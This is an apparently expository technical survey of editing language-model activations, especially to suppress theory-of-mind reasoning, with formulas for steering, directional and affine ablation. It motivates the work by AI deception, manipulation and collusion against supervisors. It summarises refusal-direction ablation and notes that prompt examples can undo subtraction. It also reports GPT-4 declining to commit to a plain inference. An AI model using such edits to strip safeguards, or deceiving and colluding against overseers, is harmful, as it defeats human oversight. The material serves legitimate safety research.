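# Selectively suppressing capabilities in language models by editing their activations

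## Capabilities, dispositions and edits to a model's activations

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In the process, it computes activations, which are vectors of numbers, one for each layer of the network at each token of the text. Anyone who has the model's weights can read and change these numbers while the model runs. Activation editing means changing them deliberately, usually along a direction that researchers compute from pairs of contrasting prompts. Some edits are meant to change a model's dispositions, such as its tendency to refuse requests. Removing one ability while leaving the rest intact is harder. Social reasoning, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and know, is a natural test case because a model needs it both to understand users and to deceive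 them.

### From text to next-token scores

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, called the token's embedding. Each token position has its own residual stream, a running total that starts as this embedding. The layers then run in order, and each contains two kinds of component, attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head at the tenth token can draw on the streams of the first ten tokens but not on later ones. The MLP works on one position at a time, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that researchers often treat it as the place where more abstract processing happens.

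Both components add their output to the stream and overwrite nothing. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) writes the MLP's step at position $i$ of layer $l$ as

$$h_i^{(l)} \leftarrow h_i^{(l)\prime} + \mathrm{MLP}\big(h_i^{(l)\prime}\big),$$

where $h_i^{(l)\prime}$ is the stream after the attention heads of that layer have made their additions. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into one number per token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities for the next token.

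Editing is practical because each layer adds its output to a running total. A vector that a researcher inserts at layer 10 stays in that total, and every later layer computes from the altered sum. Removing information is less reliable, because a later layer may compute it again from what remains.

### Properties as directions

To edit one property, a researcher needs to know where it sits in these vectors. The usual working assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, which *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) summarises as the claim that models encode high-level concepts as linear directions in activation space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) offers a formal version. If a state $h$ encodes the concepts $C_1$ to $C_n$, and each concept $C_i$ has its own vector $c_i$, then

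$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i.$$

If that were the whole truth, suppressing a concept would mean finding its vector and taking it out of the sum.

*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) shows how to look for such a vector. It uses pairs of short stories that differ only in the closing phrase, where a character either "thinks" the book is in some place or "goes to get" it from there. Matched inputs like these form a contrast pair. The researchers subtracted the activations for one version from those for the other to get what they call a think vector. They then tested the vector on OLMo 2 7B Instruct, an open model, using "goes to get" stories about a mistaken character. The model gave more correct answers when they added the vector to its activations and fewer when they subtracted it. Adding a multiple of a vector to a model's activations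 is called steering.

Researchers dispute how far the hypothesis holds. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) supports it by noting that neural networks compute largely by matrix multiplication, which can handle straight directions with little distortion. But there is also evidence that several features can share one direction, or that a single feature can spread over a curved surface. The paper concludes that the strong claim, that every feature has its own clean direction, is almost certainly false, though directions approximate some features well enough to be useful. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds that a claim that a feature has a direction is definite only when it specifies the model, the location inside it, the definition of the feature and the dataset. A direction for social reasoning found with one set of stories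 at one layer therefore cannot be assumed to hold for other stories or layers without testing.

The hypothesis is also harder to apply to capabilities. A direction might well represent that a sentence concerns somebody's belief, which is a property of the text. But working out what the belief is takes several steps across layers and positions, and the hypothesis does not imply that a procedure has a direction. An edit can only target information the procedure uses.

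### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

Psychologists call the core of social reasoning theory of mind. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a taxonomy from Google DeepMind (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), defines it as the ability to reason about others' mental states, such as beliefs, desires and intentions, and describes its use in predicting and explaining behaviour. The taxonomy places theory of mind within the wider faculty of social cognition, alongside social perception and social skills.

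The classic test is the false-belief task, which Wimmer and Perner gave to children in the early 1980s. In the story, Maxi and his mother put chocolate in a blue cupboard, and his mother moves it to a green one while he is at the playground. Children are asked where Maxi will look when he gets home. To answer "the blue one", a child has to distinguish where the chocolate is from where Maxi believes it is. Kouwenhoven and colleagues report that none of the three- to four-year-olds managed this, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

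*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B performed at ceiling on the standard false-belief test, even with newly written stories. The models did worse when the stories were slightly altered. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an altered story in which a character finds popcorn in a transparent bag labelled "chocolate". The character can see the popcorn and so holds no false belief, but GPT-3.5 often answered as if the bag were opaque. Strachan and colleagues also gave altered stories to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations, which weakens the evidence against the models.

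A newer test is harder to pass with memorised scripts. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) gave two language models a profession each and had them try to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. In one condition, only the first player knew the other's profession, so the sensible choice for both was the word that fitted the second player. Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated almost every time, while most of the other 13 models did so in 20–30% of games. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini struggled unless it was prompted to reflect on what its partner knew. The result matters for editing because outside researchers can edit only models whose weights they hold, and most of the open models in this test (1 to 31 billion parameters) had little of this ability to begin with.

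### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability is what a model can do when someone asks it and helps it to do so. A disposition is what the model tends to do among the things it is able to do; several recent papers say "propensity" instead. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, turn this difference into mathematics. For a capability of level $\theta$ and a task of difficulty $b$, they use the standard model of test theory:

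$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The curve climbs from 0 to 1 as $\theta$ grows, and $a$ sets how steeply. More of a capability never hurts. With a disposition, both too little and too much can spoil the result, so each task has a band from $b_l$ to $b_u$ and the curve becomes a hill:

$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big),$$

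where $A$ scales the peak to 1. Their example is a choice between \$10 for certain, an even chance of \$30 and a 1% chance of \$500. The middle option has the highest expected value, \$15. A very timid chooser takes the first and a reckless one the last, although both may be perfectly able to multiply. If $b_u$ goes to infinity, the second factor goes to 1 and the capability curve returns.

Dispositions are also easy to change. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues gave twelve models seven graded instructions, from strongly biased one way to strongly biased the other. For most combinations of model and disposition, the measured level correlated with the requested level at 0.9 or more. The models' weights, and therefore their capabilities, stayed the same throughout. However, a model's description of itself is a poor guide to its dispositions. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in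 LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found that many of the 25 models they tested described themselves as thinking before acting but recommended impulsive actions to users.

Capabilities and dispositions are closely related in social behaviour. Burnell and colleagues list deception and persuasion among social skills, which makes them capabilities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes Machiavellianism and cooperativeness among 28 dispositions. A model could be skilled at deception but rarely attempt it, or the reverse.

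### A wrong answer and its possible causes

If a model answers that Maxi will look in the green cupboard, the form of the question may have caused the error, rather than an inability to track his belief. Small models, and base models that haven't been trained to follow instructions, have trouble with the question format itself, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Researchers can avoid this problem by giving the model an unfinished sentence and comparing the probabilities of the two possible endings.

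Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 models on 192 versions of the false-belief task and found that the wording mattered a great deal. After its initial training, OLMo 2 13B chose the right place in 54% of false-belief stories when the sentence said that the character "goes to get" the object, and in 94% when it said "thinks". In control stories, where the character sees the object move, "thinks" cut the model's accuracy from 90% to 19%. The word seems to push the model towards whichever place the object is not in. Someone who tested only the false-belief stories with "thinks" would have concluded that the model understood other minds almost perfectly. The 1B version scored below 30% on false-belief stories with either wording, so it is more likely to simply lack the ability.

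The clearest example of unwillingness comes from a related test. Strachan and colleagues told GPT-4 about Lisa, who calls her friend Jill's curtains horrible just after Jill has bought them, and asked whether Lisa knew that they were new. GPT-4 mostly replied that the story did not provide enough information, which was scored as an error. When the researchers asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or did not know, GPT-4 got every item right, so it could draw the inference but was disposed not to commit to it. LLaMA2-70B, by contrast, seemed to score well without drawing the inference. It outscored the human participants on the original questions, whose correct answer is always "no", but its answers hardly changed when new stories implied that the speaker did know.

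An edited model's score can fall for several reasons. If it falls on false-belief questions, the edit may have removed the model's ability to infer what someone believes, made the model more cautious, or disturbed its response to a word like "thinks".

### For and against removing social reasoning

The case for removing theory of mind from a model starts with its role in deception. A strategic deceiver has to represent what somebody else believes and how that belief might change, so *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) and *AI Deception* (2025) both count theory of mind among the capabilities that strategic deception needs. A model without it could still say false things, but it would have trouble tailoring them to a particular listener. In *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Nguyen (2025) extends the worry to models that use personal information for social engineering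 or build unwarranted trust, and to AI agents that exploit one another or collude against their supervisors. Much of the survey's evidence concerns related skills, such as guessing a writer's age or education from a text. The claim that a better theory of mind would make these harms worse is therefore a reasonable forecast rather than an established finding.

One reason to suppress a capability rather than train a better disposition is that dispositions can fail under pressure. *Capability Is Not Propensity* (Shah, Kartik and Karkar, 2026) tested seven models by asking them to help one side in local disputes, such as where to put a shelter. When the user wanted the sharpest framing and only brief caveats, the models' support for manipulation rose by 1.17 points on a five-point scale, and their preservation of opposing concerns fell by 1.67. Claude Haiku refused or redirected every open request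 to fake a consensus, but its responses also shifted in this direction under the subtler pressure. The study is a pilot with ten scenarios and an AI judge, but it shows how a model that refuses blatant requests to manipulate can still give in to subtler ones, which it could not do if it lacked the capability.

The argument against removing theory of mind from a model is that ordinary help depends on the same inferences as manipulation. Strachan and colleagues observe that when a friend near a closed window says it is a bit hot, it takes theory of mind to hear a request to open it. Users often make indirect requests like this, and a coding assistant also has to guess what its user meant. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with weak social understanding to do poorly in complex dealings with people, though they add that this still needs empirical work. *PICTURE* (2026), which presents a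 method for improving false-belief reasoning, acknowledges that its gains could help chatbots exploit users' mistaken beliefs but could also make systems more empathetic. Nguyen looks for ways to keep the useful part of theory of mind while reducing the risk, and names activation editing as one of them. This would work only if the two parts are separable. If manipulation and good listening use the same inference, removing it would take away both, and editing could target only the disposition to manipulate.

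### Three kinds of edit

Researchers use three main families of edit. Subtraction, which is steering with a negative multiple, removes a fixed amount of a concept's vector from the activations. Directional ablation sets the activations' component along one direction to zero. Linear concept erasure changes the activations so that no linear classifier can predict a given label from them better than a constant guess.

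In each case, the question is whether an edit can reduce the target ability without affecting anything else. There is particular reason to doubt this for social reasoning, because *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) traces false-belief answers partly to attention heads that track any mismatch between a representation and the current state of the world, whether or not the representation belongs to a mind.

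## Specifying the capability and writing the contrast pairs

Social reasoning covers too many skills to suppress or test as one capability. Before writing contrast pairs, a researcher has to decide which skills the edit should remove and which it should leave intact.

### The parts of theory of mind

The ATOMS framework, which comes from research on young children, divides theory of mind into seven parts. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp et al., 2026) uses it to classify tests for language models.

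| Part | What the model has to work out |
|---|---|
| Beliefs | What someone takes to be true, even if it is false |
| Intentions | What someone is trying to do, as distinct from what they do |
| Desires | What someone wants |
| Emotions | What someone feels, including feelings they hide |
| Knowledge | Who knows what, and how that affects their actions |
| Perception | What someone can see or hear from where they are |
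| Non-literal speech | Whether a remark is ironic, joking or a lie |

Most existing tests focus on beliefs. Of the 20 tests that Tsvilodub and colleagues classified, 15 involve beliefs, three involve desires and one involves knowledge. Two standard sets of false-belief stories involve only beliefs.

Karimi-Malekabadi, Abdurahman and colleagues (2026), in *Theory Trace Card*, object to treating such sets as measures of theory of mind in general. Psychologists usually separate cognitive theory of mind (reasoning about beliefs, intentions and knowledge) from affective theory of mind (understanding feelings and social motives), and false-belief stories test only the cognitive kind. They worry that people take a high score as proof of broad social competence. Suppression carries the opposite risk, because a model that fails every false-belief question after an edit might still recognise jealousy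 or irony as well as before.

A testable target for suppression would be something like "predicting what a character will do because of a false belief". The abilities to preserve could then be recognising emotions, understanding irony and keeping track of objects.

### Three kinds of contrast

The usual way to get a direction from contrast pairs is to record the activations on each side, at the same layer and token position, and subtract one average from the other. For $n$ pairs with activations $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$, the difference-in-means vector is

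$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(a_i^+ - a_i^-\big).$$

If activations are sums of concept vectors $c_k$, as the linear representation hypothesis has it, and $s_k$ is the strength of each concept, the formula becomes

$$v = \sum_k \big(\bar{s}_k^{\,+} - \bar{s}_k^{\,-}\big)\,c_k,$$

where the bars mark averages over each side. A concept drops out only if it is equally strong on both sides on average. Every other concept stays in the vector, including ones the researcher never thought about.

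A task contrast compares inputs that need an ability with inputs that do not. Neuroscientists use this design to find the brain regions involved in theory of mind. Tsvilodub and colleagues adapted it to pick out units in language models before switching them off. They had GPT-5 write 100 items for each of 14 conditions, with the items modelled on stories from brain-imaging studies.

The two sides of a task contrast also differ in subject matter, so the vector may encode the topic (people and their thoughts) or the type of task (a question about a belief) instead of the inference the task requires. A model can detect the topic or task type from a word or two, while the inference may have little effect on an average taken at one layer and one token. Subtracting the vector could then remove the information that a question concerns a belief but leave the inference intact.

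An answer contrast uses the same story and question on both sides and appends the right answer to one and a wrong answer to the other. The story and question cancel, leaving the difference between right and wrong answers. That difference might be a general signal of correctness that also appears in questions about history or arithmetic. In false-belief stories the right answer is also always the object's first location, so the vector could just encode "the first place". Adding true-belief stories, in which the right answer is the second location, removes that problem. A harder problem to fix is that subtracting the vector might make the model choose the wrong place every time. The model must still be tracking the belief to avoid the right place so consistently.

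An instruction contrast again keeps the story and question the same, but begins one prompt with an instruction to consider what each character believes and the other with an instruction to ignore it. The resulting vector captures the difference between the two instructions. Subtracting it may do little more than a prompt would, changing the model's disposition so that it behaves as if told not to reason about beliefs, even though it still can.

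The three kinds of contrast can produce different vectors. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) computed vectors for 36 behaviours from seven combinations of appended answers, instructions and worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour had similar average steering effects, even though their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. These behaviours were dispositions, and the results may not hold for capabilities.

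### A false belief, a false photograph and a plain description

The best-known control for a false-belief story is a false-photograph story, which Zaitchik introduced in 1990. A photograph, like a belief, can be out of date, but understanding it doesn't require reasoning about a mind. As Sahin and colleagues note, one region of the human brain responds much more strongly to false beliefs than to false photographs, which is why the control became standard. Here is a matched set, adapted from one of the stories that Tsvilodub and colleagues used:

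- False belief: Tom leaves his keys in the bowl and goes for a run. Mia moves them to the drawer. When Tom returns, he will look in the ...
- False photograph: Tom photographs his keys in the bowl. Mia moves them to the drawer. In the photograph, the keys are in the ...
- Plain description: Tom's keys are in the bowl. Mia's desk has a drawer. The keys are in the ...

| Feature | False belief | False photograph | Plain description |
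|---|---|---|---|
| Tom, Mia, keys, bowl and drawer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The keys move | Yes | Yes | No |
| Something represents the old location | Yes | Yes | No |
| The question concerns a person's mind | Yes | No | No |
| The question asks for a prediction | Yes | No | No |
| Correct answer | Bowl | Bowl | Bowl |

Subtracting the activations for the plain description from those for the false-belief story cancels the characters, the objects and the answer. The resulting vector still combines the object's move, the outdated representation, the character's mind and the prediction, so editing along it could damage the model's ability to follow any story in which things change.

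Subtracting the false-photograph story also cancels the move and the outdated representation, leaving the mind and the prediction. Rewording the question as "Tom thinks the keys are in the ..." would remove the prediction but add the word "thinks", which Kouwenhoven and colleagues found can shift a model's answers by itself. Tom also appears in the photograph story, so if the model tracks his beliefs without being asked, the subtraction cancels that tracking too.

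The false-photograph control could also remove too much. Sahin and colleagues found that directions computed from photograph stories also change a model's answers to belief questions, so the part that cancels may account for much of the effect. Researchers can expect a strong edit that damages other abilities if they use the plain description, and a more specific edit that may have little effect if they use the photograph.

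Belief stories can also be compared with each other. In one version Tom misses the move, and in the other he watches it. Watching the move would normally change the correct answer from the bowl to the drawer, so Sahin and colleagues swapped the two locations in one of the stories to keep the answer the same. The pair then differs in whether Tom's belief still matches the world. They also wrote pairs in which the answer changes but whether the belief matches the world stays the same, and built both kinds for photographs and for Python code. In Python, `b = a.copy()` keeps the old values of a list when `a` later changes, while `b = a` does not.

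A contrast pair can also use the same story twice and change only the question. In one pair from Tsvilodub and colleagues, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch turns her offer into 1 euro and Ben rejects it. One question asks what Ben believes about Nora, and the other asks how much money he will have. Because the story is identical in both prompts, its content can't contribute to the vector, though the questions and their possible answers still differ.

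### Why pairs for a disposition are easier to write

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) covers 40 datasets, most of them about a model's persona. Each item is a question with two options, one of which shows the trait. The researchers appended the letter of each option in turn and computed the steering vector from the difference in activations. The model can easily give either answer, so the vector only has to represent the choice between them, and subtracting it shifts the model towards the other answer.

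A false-belief question lacks this symmetry, because any model can answer it wrongly but only a model with the ability can reliably answer it correctly. If the model fails an item, its activations may contain no successful inference to capture, and a task contrast built on that item will mostly record the topic. It makes sense to keep only the items that the unedited model solves, and to ask each in more than one form to exclude lucky guesses. When testing their edits, Tsvilodub and colleagues similarly used only datasets on which the unedited model scored above chance.

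### Confounds

A confound is anything besides the target that differs between the two sides of a pair. For social reasoning, the most obvious confound is topic, since stories about beliefs contain people and many control texts do not. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore included plain descriptions of people among their controls. They also used a separate model that turns sentences into vectors to compare the GPT-5 stories with the original ones. The descriptions of people stood out because the originals covered only physical appearance, while the GPT-5 versions also mentioned things like habits.

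Length and emotional tone are easier to check. In a small independent project on a web forum, the author wrote 135 pairs of more and less humane responses and used them to compute a direction for "pro-human values" in the open model OLMo-3-32B. The author matched the responses roughly for length and removed the directions for length and sentiment. The resulting direction had a cosine of about zero with a new sentiment direction computed from separate texts. It overlapped slightly (0.15) with a direction for taking action rather than staying passive, because the humane responses often involved doing something. The author also wrote six pairs in which both responses were equally assertive but one was kind and the other cruel, and the kind response scored higher on the direction in all six. A similar check would suit false-belief stories, which often involve tricks or unpleasant surprises that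 a photograph story may lack.

Balancing the data does not always solve the problem. Tan and colleagues randomised whether A or B, and whether "Yes" or "No", stood for the trait, so that the vector would not just encode a letter or a word. The models still responded more strongly to steering when the trait had a particular letter, and that letter varied between datasets. Because the bias lies in how the model reacts to the vector, researchers have to measure it separately for each arrangement of the answers.

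Some irrelevant features enter the vector by chance. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, tried to filter them out with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents an activation as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. They kept the features that differed most between the two sides of the contrast pairs and recomputed the vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of responses that steering moved to the desired behaviour rose from 16% to 26% for sycophancy and from 38% to 46% for cooperating with other AIs, but fell from 34% to 32% for refusal. The filtered results are the best of four filter settings on 50 prompts per behaviour, so each gain is only about four or five responses. Filtering also cannot remove a systematic confound, because the filter keeps features that consistently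 differ between the two sides.

### How many pairs, and which vectors work

Around 150 pairs are usually enough for a stable vector. In his thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs for each of 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, then compared it with vectors from smaller random subsets. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity with the reference passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. The subsets came from the same 500 pairs, so the agreement looks slightly better than it would with fresh data. Braun and colleagues found that vectors for the same behaviour varied widely when computed from only 5 to 30 pairs. Adding pairs reduces random error but doesn't correct the error caused by badly matched pairs.

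Even a stable vector may steer poorly. Braun and colleagues found that steering moved about a third of all test items away from the desired answer, with a range from 3% to 50% across datasets. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for properties of the pairs that predict such failures. They measured steerability as the rate at which the gap between the logits of the two answers grows as the multiple of the vector increases. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

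$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^-)},$$

which divides the squared distance between the two averages by the total variance within the two sides. A close second was consistency, the average cosine between $v$ and the difference for each individual pair. A low value means that the pairs disagree about which way the property points.

Across six models and 38 datasets, the correlation between signal-to-noise ratio and steerability ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 depending on the model. Pooled over models, it was 0.74 after the researchers controlled for either the layer or the dataset. To see why the two are correlated, they generated artificial activations with a known true direction. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the computed vector matched that direction.

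Both measures take little compute and are worth checking before any steering. A low score is a good reason to rewrite the pairs, but a high score is weaker evidence that the pairs are good, since false-belief stories and weather reports would also separate cleanly and consistently. The datasets were all multiple-choice and covered persona, truthfulness and safety, so the correlation may not hold for a capability like theory of mind.

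### Separating the two sides does not mean controlling the model

Researchers often check a direction with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the activations. If a probe can tell false-belief stories from photograph stories, the activations contain the information needed to distinguish them, but the model may not use it. *Representation Without Control* (2026) therefore treats probing and steering together as a stricter test than probing alone.

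The best direction for reading is also usually a poor choice for steering. Suppose that an activation has two components. The concept adds 1 to the first, while random variation adds the same amount to both. The best detector subtracts the second component from the first to cancel the variation, so its direction is $(1, -1)$. But the concept changes only the first component, so the difference between the average activations with and without it is $(1, 0)$. Steering along $(1, -1)$ would also change the second component.

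Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in three models with a family of directions,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu,$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the averages and $\Sigma_W$ describes the variation within each side. A small $\lambda$ corrects strongly for that variation, as a good detector does, and a very large $\lambda$ gives back the difference-in-means vector. The researchers set each steering strength so that all directions disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, steering favoured directions closer to the difference in means than probing did, in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. This is a good reason to build an edit from the difference in means rather than from a probe's weights.

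Steering can fail even when the relevant information can be read accurately from a model's activations. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that linear directions could partly distinguish three kinds of failure on medical questions (about 51% accuracy, against 35% for a random control), but steering with fixed vectors did not correct them.

The choice of layer raises the same difficulty. In the forum project on OLMo-3-32B, the direction separated held-out pairs perfectly at all five layers tested, from layer 16 to layer 48 of 64, so reading accuracy was no help in choosing which one to steer. Steering worked cleanly at layer 24. At layer 32 it worked at moderate strength but became unstable or reversed at higher strength, and at layers 40 and 48 it had almost no effect. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports a similar gap in three multimodal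 models. The best layer for reading ranged from 29% of the way through the network to the very end, while the best layer for steering ranged from 48% to 74%.

Later layers can undo an edit. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered with a probe's weights at a single layer where the probe performed close to its best. This changed the activations at that layer, but the change faded within a few layers and the model's behaviour stayed the same. Steering at a range of layers changed the output.

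*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes a way to choose the layer in advance using the logit lens, which applies the model's unembedding matrix to a middle layer's activations to see which token they already favour. Across 24 sets of simple questions with two possible answers, the lens's best accuracy predicted the strength of steering with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Before Billa matched the sets for wording, size and number of answers, the correlation was 0.18 and not significant, so differences in task format can easily hide a real effect.

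The lens can also miss directions that work. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), steering worked in ten of 72 combinations of task and model even though the answer could not be decoded with the lens. In only three could the answer be decoded when steering failed. When the task was to name a country's capital, adding a vector at layer 4 of a Llama model produced 88% accuracy, but the correct answer was among the lens's top ten tokens less than 6% of the time. A researcher who relied on the lens alone might therefore reject an early layer that would work. It is safer to test the edit itself at each layer on a separate set of stories.

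Most of these experiments tested whether adding a vector can produce a behaviour. Suppression also requires the model to depend on the vector's direction for the ability. If the model can reach the same answer another way, removing the direction will change very little.

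## Subtracting a direction or projecting it out

Researchers can suppress a concept by subtracting its contrast vector from the activations or by ablating that vector's direction. Subtraction lowers the concept's level by the same amount in every activation, which preserves the differences in level between inputs, while ablation removes those differences.

### From contrast pairs to an edited answer

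The standard recipe for steering is contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, developed for dispositions such as corrigibility (willingness to accept changes from developers). It has five steps:

1. Collect activations. The researchers ran both prompts of each contrast pair through the model and recorded the residual stream at one token. Their prompts were multiple-choice questions with an answer appended, and they used the token of the answer's letter.
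2. Take the difference in means. This gives one vector for each layer.
3. Choose a layer. They tried every layer with multiples of 1 and −1 on 50 held-out questions. In the 7B model, which has 32 layers, layer 13 and its neighbours had the largest effect.
4. Choose a strength. They tried larger multiples and stopped where the quality of the text began to suffer.
5. Generate text. They added the chosen multiple of the vector at every token after the prompt, and the rest of the model ran as usual.

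Subtraction is sometimes less effective than addition. In the 13B model, adding the corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, while subtracting it lowered the probability only to 0.45. Four of the other six behaviours also changed more under addition. Some of those four started low and had little room to fall, but corrigibility had room to fall further. Researchers who want to suppress something should therefore choose the layer and strength by testing subtraction itself.

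In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed a vector at every layer for each token that the chat format places after the user's instruction. They picked the vector whose removal reduced refusals most, subject to three conditions. Adding the vector had to cause refusals, and removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts nearly unchanged (a KL divergence below 0.1, where 0 means identical predictions). The vector also could not come from the last fifth of the layers, where directions correspond closely to particular output words. Removing such a direction might only stop the model from beginning a sentence with "I", as in "I cannot". With a false-belief story, the equivalent mistake would be an edit that stops the model from writing "bowl". Across 13 models, the chosen layer was between 26% and 78% of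 the way through the network.

The strength is easiest to interpret if the vector keeps its original length, as in *Steering Awareness* (2025). Subtracting it at strength 1 then moves the average capability activation exactly onto the control average. If the researcher rescales every vector to length 1, the same strength can change activations by a larger proportion at one layer than at another, because activations differ in size between layers.

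### Three formulas

Let $h$ be an activation, $v$ the difference-in-means vector and $m$ the strength. Subtraction is

$$h' = h - m\,v.$$

The other two edits use only the direction of $v$, so they start from the unit vector $r = v/\lVert v\rVert$. The number $r^\top h$ measures how far $h$ extends along $r$. Directional ablation removes that component:

$$h' = h - (r^\top h)\,r.$$

Affine ablation removes it too, but then puts back the component that control items have on average. If $\mu^-$ is the control mean, then

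$$h' = h - (r^\top h)\,r + (r^\top \mu^-)\,r.$$

An example in two dimensions shows how the edits differ. Suppose activations average $(4,1)$ on items that need the capability and $(1,1)$ on control items. The difference is $v = (3,0)$, so $r = (1,0)$. We then apply each edit with $m = 1$ to two new activations, $(5,2)$ from a false-belief question and $(1,2)$ from a weather report.

| Edit | False-belief question (5, 2) | Weather report (1, 2) | Distance between them |
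|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | (2, 2) | (−2, 2) | 4 |
| Directional ablation | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 0 |
| Affine ablation | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 0 |

Subtraction moves both activations by the same amount. The false-belief question started above the capability average, so its first coordinate ends at 2, still above the control average of 1. The weather report was already at the control average and ends at −2, which is unusual for either kind of text. Raising the multiple to $m = 4/3$ brings the false-belief question down to 1 but pushes the weather report to −3. The two activations differ by 4 at any strength, so later layers can still distinguish them.

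Directional ablation sets the first coordinate to 0 in both cases, so later layers can no longer use it to distinguish the two inputs. However, 0 is not the normal value for text that doesn't need the capability. Affine ablation removes the same information but sets the coordinate to 1, the control average, which leaves this weather report's activation unchanged.

All three edits leave the second coordinate unchanged. If that coordinate also holds information the model needs for false-belief questions, the model may still answer them. Ablation makes the two groups' averages coincide, which is enough to keep any linear classifier at that layer from telling the groups apart, but a later layer can combine the remaining coordinates nonlinearly.

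### Why zero does not mean absent

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, proposed the affine edit because directional ablation treats zero as the absence of a concept. They argue that this is wrong in practice because most behaviours are normally present to some degree and typical activations lie far from zero. In their tests, directional ablation failed most clearly on Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network rather than a transformer. The ablated model produced strings of digits and word fragments, while the affine edit gave fluent text. This was one unusual model, and Arditi and colleagues had used plain ablation successfully on 13 transformers, but the correction adds almost no computation.

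Marshall and colleagues also added an adjustable multiple of $v$ after the affine edit, so that 0 stands for the control average and 1 for the average with the behaviour. In Llama 3 8B, 0 and 1 did not give full control over refusal, so matching the control average along one direction did not fully reproduce the behaviour of control prompts. Settings of −0.5 and 1.5 worked better. In the example above, −0.5 would put the first coordinate at −0.5 rather than 1. They suggest that the vector may be imperfect or that ablation may leave some of the concept behind.

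Ablation can also be partial. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) multiplies each activation's component along the direction by an adjustable coefficient and adds the result back to the activation. Larger components therefore get larger corrections, whereas adding the same vector to every activation can correct some inputs too much and others too little. A coefficient of −1 is directional ablation. With −0.5, the false-belief question in the example would go from 5 to 2.5 and the weather report from 1 to 0.5.

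Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer an explanation of what subtraction does to behaviour. They treat the model as if it were weighing a concept $c$, such as a persona, against its alternative $c'$, given a prompt $x$:

$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}.$$

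Steering shifts the first term on the right by the same amount for every prompt, and examples in the prompt change the second. Suppose the total is 1, which means a 73% chance of behaving according to $c$. A subtraction that lowers the total by 3, to −2, reduces the chance to 12%, but examples that raise the total by 3 would bring it back to 73%. When the researchers fitted this kind of model to Llama-3.1-8B's answers in five persona tests, its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with Llama's actual probabilities. The tests involved dispositions, including psychopathy and Machiavellianism, but if capabilities behave similarly, a user could undo a moderate subtraction by adding enough worked examples to the prompt.

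### Writing the edit into the weights

A researcher can make directional ablation permanent by changing the model's weights, as Arditi and colleagues showed. Attention and MLP components both end by multiplying some vector $z$ by an output matrix $W$ and adding the result to the stream $x$. Ablating $r$ after this addition gives

$$(I - rr^\top)(x + Wz) = (x - rr^\top x) + (W - rr^\top W)\,z,$$

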